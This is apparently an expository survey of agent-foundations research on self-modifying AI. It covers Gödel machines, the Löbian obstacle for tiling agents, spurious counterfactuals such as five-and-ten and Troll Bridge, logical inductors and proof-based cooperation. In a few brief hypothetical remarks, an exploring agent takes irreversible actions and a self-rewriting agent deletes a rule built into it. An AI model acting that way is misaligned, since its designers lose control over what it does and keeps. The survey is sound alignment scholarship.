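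Yudkowsky suggested splitting the machine into a problem solver and a verifier. A rewrite of the problem solver would have to raise expected utility, assuming the verifier accepts only correct theorems. A new verifier would have to accept only proofs that the old one would accept. But some of the code would then be permanent, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure the argument worked. He also wanted an AI that could do more than preserve its initial logic, for example by weighing the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics.

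Another option was to let the machine assume that a weaker theory is consistent. Yudkowsky, as quoted in a reply by Fidika (2004) in the same thread, calls the weaker theory Theory-0 and the stronger one Theory-1. A prover using Theory-1 could write a successor that it can prove consistent, but the successor would use Theory-0 and could not approve any further rewrites.

Fidika himself blamed a limit on complexity. Suppose somebody asks an AI for the first string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits can print. The AI's code, the question and the number n together form a program, which is shorter than n bits when n is large enough. Any string the AI prints is therefore a wrong answer. Fidika added that the AI couldn't recognise a successful design even if somebody showed it one. But this limit applies to every program and doesn't explain why a machine should have trouble approving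 a modest improvement.

In an earlier reply, Ames (2004) pointed out that people change their minds without complete proof and test their ideas against reality. An AI could do the same if it accepted a small amount of doubt. But to act on probable improvements, it must estimate how probable they are, which turned out to be the hardest part of the problem.

Wei Dai then proposed choosing the axioms so that the machine could prove a new verifier raises expected utility only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs, but faster. He admitted that such a machine would miss many improvements and couldn't correct mistakes in its axioms. Yudkowsky's reply of 22 October asked which axioms would do this, and it is here that he used the phrase "reflective expected utility". His question concerned several kinds of proof:

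- A chess program can skip many moves by a method called alpha-beta search. One can prove that it always chooses as well as a full search would, without examining every game. This is a fact about certainty.
- Another shortcut might guess the best move correctly most of the time. Proving that it is *probably* worth using requires axioms about probability and utility, and Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for such proofs.
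- A theorem prover might rewrite the chess program. Proving that this prover has a certain expected utility means proving something about the worth of its proofs. If the prover can also rewrite itself, its own future proofs are among them.

Reflective expected utility is the last of these problems. Yudkowsky had read nothing about it and thought both it and the more general problem were "unsolved, perhaps even unconsidered". He added that the literature was too large for anyone to be sure.

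Goertzel suggested that an inconsistent system might escape the limits of its axioms. In another message that day, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be able to survive a contradiction without believing everything. But he saw no use in an inconsistent system unless it somehow tended to prove true and useful things. Such a system could prove its own consistency, but it could prove anything else as easily. In a November message headed *Calculemus*, Goertzel (2004) called Schmidhuber's work beautiful in theory but unlikely ever to lead to anything practical.

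Seven years later, readers of LessWrong were still arguing about Wei Dai's answer. In the thread *AI reflection problem*, some thought it had settled the matter. One critic replied that the machine could copy its theorem prover but not the rule that allowed the copying. The actions that rule approves are good if the prover is consistent, but the machine can't prove they are good without assuming that consistency. Another noticed that because the Gödel machine compares new code with its old code, it may accept a rewrite of itself yet refuse to build the same program as a separate machine and hand over control to it.

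### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies a simpler case in which agents deal only in certainties. It calls an agent "tiling" if it will approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose a parent agent has a goal G and reasons in a theory T. It does an action only if T proves that the action will achieve G. It wants to build a child with the same goal, theory and rule, perhaps because the child will run on a faster computer. To approve this, it must prove in T that the child will achieve G. Let b be any action the child might take, and let φ be the statement "if the child does b, then G". The parent can reason as follows:

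1. The child does b only if it has proved φ in T. So if the child does b, then □φ.
2. Suppose the child does b. Then □φ.
3. If □φ → φ, then φ is true.
4. The child does b, and φ says that G follows. So the child achieves G.

The third step is the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ. So before the child acts, the parent would have to prove that each action the child might take leads to G. This defeats the purpose of building a child that can work things out for itself.

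If the child shows the parent a proof t of φ, the parent can check each line and accept φ. T can prove "if t is a proof of φ, then φ" for each individual t, but it can't in general prove this for all t at once. Because t doesn't appear in the conclusion, the general statement is equivalent to "if there is a proof of φ, then φ". A contributor to *AI reflection problem* had proposed the general statement as a solution, and others showed that it leads back to Löb's theorem.

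This seems far too strict, since most rewrites leave most of the program unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that accepts a rewrite only if it can prove the rewrite is safe in a certain sense. They show that the agent can justify minor changes under some assumptions about the outside world.

### Successors with weaker theories

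The parent can trust a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can complete the argument above for a child that uses T₂, because the axioms T₃ adds to T₂ provide the third step.

But the child can only build a grandchild that uses T₁, and the generation after that uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that reasons in this way. Yudkowsky had described this problem in 2004 with Theory-1 and Theory-0. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones it. The designers have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and each rewrite uses one up, even if it only fixes a trivial bug. The agents also lose some mathematical ability with each generation.

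Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory, Tₙ, proves that the next, Tₙ₊₁, is sound, so an agent can always approve another successor. However, Fallenstein (2013) reports in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements.

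### Leaving it to the successor

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows the harm this can do. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, the current agent either presses the button or leaves the task to its successor. Agent n uses Tₙ from the endless sequence, and presses the button unless it has proved that some later agent will. This seems a sensible rule for avoiding unnecessary work. Agent n reasons:

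1. If agent n + 1 presses the button, a later agent than me has pressed it.
2. If agent n + 1 doesn't press it, it must have proved in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent after it will.
3. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so in that case some agent after it will indeed press the button.
4. Either way, a later agent will press the button, so I can leave it.

Each agent correctly follows the rule and proves that the goal will be achieved, so none of them ever presses the button.

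Tₙ proves the false theorem that somebody presses the button at some step, but it doesn't contradict itself. For any particular step, Tₙ can prove that the agent doesn't press the button then, by exhibiting the proof that made the agent leave the button alone. But ruling out any finite number of steps leaves infinitely many others, and the theorem doesn't specify the step at which the button is pressed.

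This couldn't happen if the theories were sound. If nobody ever pressed the button, the first agent's theory would have proved a falsehood, because the agent must have proved that somebody would press it. Fallenstein's note, on joint work with Paul Christiano, therefore gives up some trust to gain soundness. It constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is *consistent*. An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can't take the third step, because a consistent theory could still be wrong about what later agents will do.

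Consistency is still enough for some purposes. Suppose a successor proves that a reactor, modelled in full by its axioms, will never overheat. If the reactor did overheat in the model, it would do so at some particular step, and the theory could prove this by calculating that step, which would contradict the earlier proof. So a consistent theory can't be wrong when it proves that something never happens, provided it could verify the event if it happened. It can't be wrong about a task with a deadline either, because it could check every step up to the deadline.

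The drawback is that the agent can trust its successors to avoid a disaster or finish a task by Friday, but not to finish it eventually. Even with a deadline, agents that take turns every hour can each leave the button to the next until the last one has to press it. This is harmless when everything is certain, because the last agent is sure to succeed. But if the button had a small chance of breaking each hour, waiting would be a mistake, and an agent would need probabilities to see this.

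An agent might also avoid the obstacle by not knowing exactly what program it is. Given some mild further axioms, no true theory can both express its own truth and identify the program that lists its theorems. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) constructs true theories that narrowly avoid this combination. Not knowing its own program would be a strange limitation for a Gödel machine, whose axioms include its initial code so that it can work out how to improve it.

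### From proof to probability

A version of the problem also arises when an agent assigns a probability to the sentence "the probability I assign to this sentence is below 30%". The sentence is false if the agent assigns it 30% and true if the agent assigns it 29%. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would be sure in both cases whether the sentence was true, so neither number would be right.

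*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes Christiano's solution, which lets the agent know its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. If the true value lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. In the example, the agent assigns a sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability is above 29.99% and below 30.001%, but thinks there is about a 30% chance that it is slightly under 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. A standard fixed-point theorem implies that a consistent assignment of this kind should exist for all sentences at once.

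This gives an agent a coherent view of its own beliefs but no way to calculate them, because the proof that the assignment exists is nonconstructive. When the work was announced, whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle was still an open question.

A simple calculation shows what an agent would need in order to approve a successor on grounds of expected utility. Suppose that whenever the successor estimates the value of an option as x, the agent's own expectation for the option, on learning this, would also be x. Write E for the agent's present expectation and V(a) for the successor's future estimate for option a. Then

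E[maxₐ V(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)]

The left side is the value of letting the successor choose, and the right side is the value of the best option available to the agent now. For example, if one of two investments is worth 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one, choosing either now has an expected value of 5. If the successor will learn which is better before it chooses, letting it choose is worth 8.

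The supposition about estimates plays the same role as □φ → φ in the Löbian argument. An agent may reasonably adopt it for a successor with a good record, but in 2004 Yudkowsky asked how the agent could *prove* it when the successor uses the agent's own procedure. *Tiling Agents* does not claim to answer this fully. Its abstract says that its methods make it possible to avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational coherence.

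### Deciding how to decide

Even an agent that trusts its procedures completely has to choose which one to use. Suppose comparing two job offers carefully would take a week. The applicant has to decide whether the comparison is worth a week, which could itself take a day, and deciding whether to spend that day takes time too. The economist Barton Lipman analysed this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He showed that, under certain technical conditions, there is a set of options large enough to include the ways of choosing among its own members, so adding another level of deciding adds nothing new.

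That makes the regress mathematically sound, but the applicant still has to start somewhere, and so does a Gödel machine. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that Schmidhuber hadn't explained how the machine chooses which proofs to attempt, and the later *Gödel Machines* paper gives an initial method. It assigns a probability P(w) to every program w that might generate a useful proof. In phase i, it runs each sufficiently probable program for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program that has a probability of 1/1,000 and needs 1,000 steps will finish in phase 20, by which point the machine will have run all the programs for a combined total of at most about two million steps. The designers choose this initial method, though the machine may replace it later.

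The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself. Suppose an agent will face various decision problems d, with weights m(d) for how likely or how frequent each is. A theory c picks the option c(d) in each problem. If s runs over the states of the world, the expected value of using the theory is

Σ P(s) Σ m(d) u(c(d), s) = Σ m(d) EU(c(d))

The two sides are equal because the order of the sums doesn't matter. Expected utility theory picks an option with the highest EU in every problem. No other theory can give a higher value on the right-hand side, so expected utility theory is the best theory to use by its own standard.

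Many of its rivals fail this test. One example is the risk-averse agent from Solomon's discussion, which squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. It first chooses between 40 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, then between another 40 and a gamble that pays 100 if the same toss lands tails. The agent values each gamble at 0.5² × 100 = 25, so it refuses both and gets 80 in total. But if it compares whole procedures before it starts, it will see that accepting both gambles pays 100 however the coin lands, and it will prefer another theory to its own. An agent that maximises expected utility values each gamble at 50, so it already accepts both.

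The proof assumes that the agent judges theories by the same probabilities and utilities it will use later, that using a theory doesn't itself reduce utility, and that the states and problems the agent faces don't depend on which theory it uses. Newcomb's problem violates the last assumption, which is why a causal decision theorist might want to become a one-boxer before the prediction. The proof also assumes that the agent will carry out the theory correctly, so it doesn't help a machine that has to establish this about itself.

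### Trusting successors since 2024

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for the Löbian obstacle in the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. The standard logic of knowledge has the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P", and the agent knows its axioms. If the agent can also form the self-referential sentences used in Löb's proof, it knows every statement, including contradictions. The standard logic of belief drops this axiom but requires the agent not to believe a contradiction. The agent then believes that its beliefs are consistent, and by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two sets of axioms that avoid the obstacle. Such logics describe what an agent can know or believe about itself, but not which successor has the higher expected utility.

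Abram Demski and two colleagues, Hsia and Rapoport, returned to utility in 2025 with a tiling theorem for updateless agents. The theorem states that an agent using a simple version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers an action that modifies the agent to the best action that doesn't. A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, sets out the theorem and tries to weaken its assumptions.

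Imagine a trader that could rewrite its code in the morning so that it will sell its shares at noon. The argument has four steps:

1. Rewriting the code is worth the same as doing some ordinary thing in the morning and selling at noon anyway. The market responds to what the trader does, not to how its code came to do it.
2. The trader expects to do at least as well if its noon action is whatever turns out to fit best with its morning action as it would with any action it could name now. The manuscript calls this assumption "faith in joint argmax".
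3. The action that fits best is also the one that the trader's own rule will pick at noon.
4. The trader already knows that it will follow its rule, so supposing that it does so changes none of its estimates.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than leaving the code alone and choosing well in the morning. The original proof requires the trader to be logically omniscient, or to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the second step, in which the trader knows how good its noon choice will be but not what it will choose.

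The manuscript first shows that if the assumption in the second step is wrong by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. It then considers an agent that faces such choices repeatedly and learns from the rewards, as in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Under further conditions, the agent's average error tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

One of these conditions is that the agent's morning choice tells it nothing about what it will do at noon. The manuscript gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, with the following values:

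| | Noon action 1 | Noon action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning action A** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Morning action B** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 whichever noon action follows. But if noon action 2 always follows A, and noon action 1 always follows B, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own later choice in place of the opaque box. Updateless decision theory was meant for problems of this kind, so the condition excludes some of the cases where the theorem would be most useful.

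The manuscript proposes two ways to do without the condition. The agent can settle for a more limited kind of optimality, or it can commit to exploring its environment by trying actions that don't look best. Exploration suits a trader that makes thousands of small decisions, but it is a poor way for an agent to learn about rewriting itself, because a bad rewrite may remove its ability to learn from the mistake. An average that tends to zero doesn't rule out one disastrous rewrite either, since a single round barely changes the average over a long enough run.

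## From 2009: agents that choose by proving facts about their own output

The tiling theorem assumes that an agent can estimate what would follow from each of its possible outputs. How to make that estimate had been the central question for Wei Dai when he introduced updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent compares what would follow if its program S returned one output rather than another. Any program that calls S will receive the chosen output, and the agent can trace what that program does next. Other programs may depend on S without calling it, such as a subroutine written in another style that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output.

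One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse always ends up with $100. To compare these outcomes, the agent must work out how the predictor's program depends on the agent's own, even if the predictor never runs the agent. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the design of one an open problem.

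### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His agent can read its own source code and that of a program, world(), which calls agent() and returns a utility:

```
agent():
    for every proof of at most max_length symbols:
        if it proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            record the pair (a, u)
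    return the action a from the pair with the largest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() once to fill the boxes and once to find out which boxes the agent takes. If both calls return "one box", the result is $1,000,000, and if both return "both boxes", it is $1,000. The agent can prove these two facts from the text of world() alone, so it takes one box.

The search always ends because there are finitely many texts of a given length and a computer can check whether each is a valid proof. Slepnev's agent also avoids the regress of mutual simulation because it doesn't run world() or itself. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can prove that the two moves will be the same without knowing what they will be. With the payoffs used earlier, it then proves that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates.

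The agent returns only one value, so most of its theorems have false premises. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but Slepnev argues that such theorems can't mislead the agent. Suppose the agent proved that it won't take both boxes. With a few more lines, it could prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, or any other sum. It would then take both boxes, making the first theorem false. So if the axioms are sound and the length limit leaves room for those extra lines, the agent never proves that it won't take both boxes. The theorem about the action the agent does take has a true premise, so its conclusion is also true.

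The agent can't complete this argument itself. To prove that it will take one box, it would have to rule out finding a proof that taking both boxes yields more, which would require proving that its axioms are consistent.

### Five and ten

Slepnev was unhappy with the length limit because nothing in the decision problem determines it. Without a limit, the agent needs another reason to stop, such as having found one theorem for each action. But it may then stop at a spurious counterfactual, a provable statement about an action's consequences that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action.

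Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can make an agent take $5 when it could have had $10. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a statement is provable in ordinary arithmetic. For each action, it tries possible values in a fixed order and records the first that it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for taking the $5 and 0 first for taking the $10, and that arithmetic can prove these facts about it. Let P be "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". A slightly rearranged version of his argument runs:

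1. Suppose P is provable. The agent tries 0 first, so it records a value of 0 for taking 10.
2. "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5" is provable from the rules of the game. The agent tries 5 first, so it records a value of 5 for taking 5.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.
4. The agent therefore doesn't take 10. P has a false premise, so P is true.
5. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it proves □P → P.
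6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
7. The agent finds that P is provable and takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. The argument fails if the agent doesn't know its search order, because in step 1 it must know which proof it would act on. With a different order, similar reasoning could lead it to take the $10 and believe something absurd about taking the $5.

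An absurd belief about the option one rejects can be harmless. In a discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski describes a person who knows she'll take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5. She might conclude that she'd have to be blind to do that, but she still gets her $10. The agent above instead believes something absurd about taking the $10, and it gets only $5.

*Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post from 2012, considers some quick fixes. One is to forbid the agent from deducing its own output. This fails because the agent could deduce a harmless-looking statement about numbers that encodes a statement about its output, and no program can recognise every such encoding. Another is to have the agent prove only what its opponent would do, then look up the payoff in a table, but somebody has to supply the table. Spurious counterfactuals about the opponent could also still make the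 agent take both boxes or defect against itself.

Even if the sensible proof is shorter, the agent may not find it first. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives an example. The agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. The other program looks for a proof of "taking 5 yields 5, and not taking 5 yields at most 5". If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes 5, and the statement is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

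This can happen without anyone being malicious. Suppose the game performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The sensible proof has to include that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can leave it out. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then take the $5.

### Playing chicken

The first substantial repair, which Slepnev credits to Vladimir Nesov, adds a rule known as "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) combines it with a provability oracle, which removes the need for a length limit. The agent works as follows:

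1. If the theory proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a value that the theory proves for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem, the theory proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If it also proved that taking one box yields $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, since the payoff can't be both amounts. The first rule would then make the agent take one box, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore proves only the sensible value for each action, and the agent takes one box.

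Nobody has shown that the agent would want to keep this rule. Benson-Tilsen says it seems to sabotage the agent's knowledge of itself, and an agent able to rewrite its code might delete the rule. The rule also works only if the agent notices every proof that bears on its choice. In the *Embedded Agency* discussion, Scott Garrabrant points out that a less orderly prover might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take 5". The first rule would not apply, but the longer statement could still complete the Löbian argument.

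A further problem arises when the agent uses probabilities, where the obvious equivalent of the rule is to take any action with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that in Christiano's framework for agents that know their own probabilities, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal, a number smaller than any ordinary positive number.

### Trying the best outcome first

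The agent took the $5 because the first value it tried for the $10 was 0, so one possible fix is to change the order in which it tries values. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on each action's true value and the first value the agent tries for it. If the theory proves that the agent won't take an action, every value for that action becomes provable, so the agent records the first one it tries.

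Trying a moderately good value first isn't enough. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 8, and the agent tries 7 first for A and 9 first for B. If the theory proved that the agent doesn't take A, the agent would record 7 for A and either 8 or 9 for B, so it would take B rather than A. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves that the agent doesn't take A, and the agent gets 8 instead of 10.

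If the agent doesn't know the true values in advance, it can guarantee the best result only by trying the highest possible value first for every action. Any action that the theory refutes then appears to have the highest possible value, so the agent takes a refuted action and the theory is unsound. Benson-Tilsen's result therefore shows that, for agents of this kind only, reordering the search is another form of the chicken rule and not a separate repair.

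Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an algorithm that searches in this way. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. They test it on a blackmailer who has a copy of the agent's source code and can plant a computer virus that would cost the agent and the blackmailer $150 million each. The agent could pay $100 million to deactivate the virus, but the blackmailer will plant it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The algorithm first considers the outcome in which the agent loses nothing. It can't prove that paying leads to this outcome, but it can prove that refusing does, so it refuses.

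However, the algorithm works only when it is choosing for itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", in a game that awards 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Medium", and therefore that if it did, it would be awarded 3. The algorithm may then recommend "Medium", although "High" is better. If the algorithm made this mistake about its own choice, the result would be a contradiction, because it would choose the action it had proved it wouldn't choose. No contradiction arises here, because the program outputs "Low" whatever the algorithm recommends.

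### Choosing at random

A third repair gives the agent a small chance of acting at random. If it sometimes takes the $10, "taking 10 yields 0" is no longer true by default, and the agent can find out that the statement is false.

Random choice causes difficulty when copies of the agent randomize independently. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent and the predictor's copy of it normally take both boxes, but each independently chooses at random 2% of the time. The copy takes one box 1% of the time, so the opaque box contains $10,000 on average, whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes therefore earns $1,000 more, just as in causal decision theory. For the agent to learn that one-boxing earns more, it and the copy would have to use the same random numbers. Slepnev's readers discussed this requirement in 2011, and one objected that it isn't realistic in problems such as the prisoner's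 dilemma. Garrabrant similarly concludes that a true source of randomness lets an agent implement causal decision theory.

Random choice can also be dangerous. Garrabrant notes that an agent that can't be reset will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead explore only in simulations of worlds where its random numbers came out differently. But this is reliable only if nobody else watches those simulations, since an observer might reward or punish the agent for what it did in them.

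One reader of the *Embedded Agency* discussion proposed giving the agent an infinitesimal chance of choosing randomly, so that it could consider every action without ever taking a bad one at random. Garrabrant replied with an example in which the agent has a twin with the same source code, facing the same choice between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own choice, it might prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, which makes taking the $10 worthless. The reader answered that the twin also has an infinitesimal chance of choosing randomly, so the agent can't prove that the twin takes the $5. That saves the proposal only if the agent can find every copy of itself and treat it as uncertain. Searching for proofs was appealing partly because the designers wouldn't have to identify the copies.

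### Simulating the predictor

An agent can lose by knowing too much, even without spurious counterfactuals. In 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, posed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor examines all proofs up to a certain length and fills the opaque box only if one of them shows that the agent will take only that box. The agent examines much longer proofs, including one that traces everything the predictor does.

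1. The agent works out what the predictor did, so it knows the amount in the opaque box. Call it c.
2. It proves that one box yields c and both boxes yield c + $1,000.
3. It takes both boxes.
4. The predictor uses a sound theory, so it can't have proved that the agent would take one box. It therefore left the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A program that takes one box without thinking gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily prove what it will do.

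The agent would benefit from deciding how to use the simulation before running it. Updateless agents already do something like this when they choose a mapping from observations to actions, but that mapping doesn't cover facts learned by calculation, which is how this agent learns the contents of the box.

A participant in the 2011 discussion classed the problem as slightly "unfair" and said there was "no good story" for such problems. The label is partly justified, because the predictor responds to both the agent's choice and whether that choice has a short proof. An agent that took one box after a very long calculation might therefore also find it empty. But excluding every problem of this kind would exclude most real predictors, because they have limited resources too.

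Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game, also due to Slepnev, in which the less capable player wins. A human plays against a machine that can fully simulate him. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human knows only that the machine is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, its best reply.

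### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, which Demski presented on LessWrong in 2019, an agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. If inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross, the troll blows up the bridge. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program with the same structure. Staying is worth 5. Crossing is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent crosses if arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and stays otherwise.

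Almost everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so the agent ought to cross. But arithmetic proves that crossing yields 0:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then its search succeeded, so "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is provable.
2. Arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so "the agent crosses" is provable too.
3. It follows that "the agent crosses and gets 10" is provable. Crossing is worth 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency.
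4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic is then inconsistent.
5. The agent therefore gets 0.

If arithmetic also proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Since arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent stays.

The chicken rule doesn't help. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it won't cross, and crosses if it finds one. Suppose also that "crossing yields 0" is provable. If the agent crosses because of the rule, arithmetic proves both that it won't cross and that it does. If it crosses because it has proved a higher value for crossing, that proof and the proof of "crossing yields 0" together show that it won't cross, so the rule applies again. In both cases arithmetic is inconsistent and crossing yields 0. So if "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable,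 and the agent doesn't cross.

### Is logical implication to blame?

One diagnosis is that "if the agent does this, then that follows" is the wrong way to express "what would happen if". *A Counterexample* supports this by examining the first step of the Troll Bridge argument, which infers from the agent's crossing that its search must have succeeded. The search causes the crossing, so the argument runs from effect to cause. When people ask what would happen if they crossed a bridge, they don't normally conclude that they must have had a proof that it was safe. Someone using a causal diagram would cut the arrow leading into the act and look only at what the act causes.

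Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that if there is a short proof that A implies B, and any proof that A implies the opposite is much longer, then B is what would happen if A were true. *A Counterexample* tests this with an agent that searches only for proofs up to a length limit. The proof that crossing yields 0 stays short, growing only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would find it and cross. The conjecture therefore wrongly implies that crossing would yield 0.

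Cutting the arrow would settle the five-and-ten problem, because the agent could replace its own output in the program with a constant 5, then with a constant 10, and compare the results. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar way of evaluating policies and agrees that it would give correct values. He studies the harder method because he wants agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction. An agent that replaces only its own output will treat a copy in another room as independent and defect against it. To replace the output of every copy, an agent would first have to find them all.

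The other diagnosis is that any agent with a sufficiently good model of itself will have this problem, however it reasons. Benson-Tilsen gives this view some support with an example of an agent that calculates conditional probabilities instead of looking for proofs. If it knows enough about itself to be certain that it won't take the $10, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, and ordinary probability theory doesn't define the result. He calls his findings "small evidence" that a logically omniscient agent may have to limit its self-knowledge.

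Uncertainty alone doesn't solve the problem either, as a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post shows. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A badly designed source of probabilities assigns 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so scoring the source on how often its statements are true won't reveal the flaw.

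This example contains no proofs, but it supports the first diagnosis because the source is judged on "if" statements that count as true whenever the agent doesn't act on them. The second diagnosis explains why the mistake is hard to avoid. Soares and Fallenstein want to know which laws of logic would break if a deterministic program returned something other than its actual output, and how this would affect other programs. They aren't sure that the question has an answer.

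### Logical inductors

Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, since an agent that hasn't yet worked out its choice can consider several options without contradiction. In 2016 he, Garrabrant and three colleagues published such a theory. In their theory, a logical inductor gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as though people were trading tickets that pay $1 if the statement is true. The prices change as the inductor calculates more. The one condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

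This gave Dai's "mathematical intuition" a precise definition and an algorithm that satisfies it, though the algorithm is far too slow to use. The prices approach consistent probabilities in the limit, and they can reflect patterns in long calculations before the calculations are finished. An agent can therefore have a sensible probability for its own output while it is still deciding, without having to condition on an impossible event.

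Logical inductors don't guarantee sensible beliefs about actions the agent never takes. A bet on what taking the $10 would yield is void if the agent takes the $5. If the agent always takes the $5, a trader with a more accurate estimate can't make money by correcting the price, so the agent may go on believing that the $10 is worth nothing.

They do suggest an approach to the stronger agent's difficulty in Newcomb's problem. The agent could use its early prices to choose how it will respond to whatever it later calculates. It would do this before simulating the predictor, when it may still expect the predictor's answer to depend on its policy. But someone has to decide when the agent should choose, because its earliest prices are little better than guesses, and if it waits too long it will already know what is in the box.

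*On decision-prediction fixed points*, an informal LessWrong post, treats having several possible self-confirming beliefs, or fixed points, as an opportunity. For example, someone may practise and improve because she believes she can, or not try because she doubts it. The post suggests that an agent built on a logical inductor should choose the most useful fixed point. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would then believe that it will take the $10. But to compare the fixed points, the agent must know what would happen under each, and the author admits to having no idea what the necessary counterfactuals would look like.

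In practice, agents that learn from experience return to random exploration, which the tiling manuscript by Demski's group also proposes. Exploration would correct a false belief about the $10, but only if taking an action at random has the same result as taking it deliberately. If a troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random, the agent can learn never to cross, because every crossing it tries will end badly and it will never learn that a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

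## From 2010: cooperation by mutual proof

Löb's theorem leads an agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller sum, because a pessimistic statement about the larger one becomes provable. The same theorem can lead two programs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Slepnev's 2010 agent could already cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and Slepnev also looked for programs that would cooperate with opponents written in a different style.

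*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest of these programs FairBot. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because every program's text corresponds to a number. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

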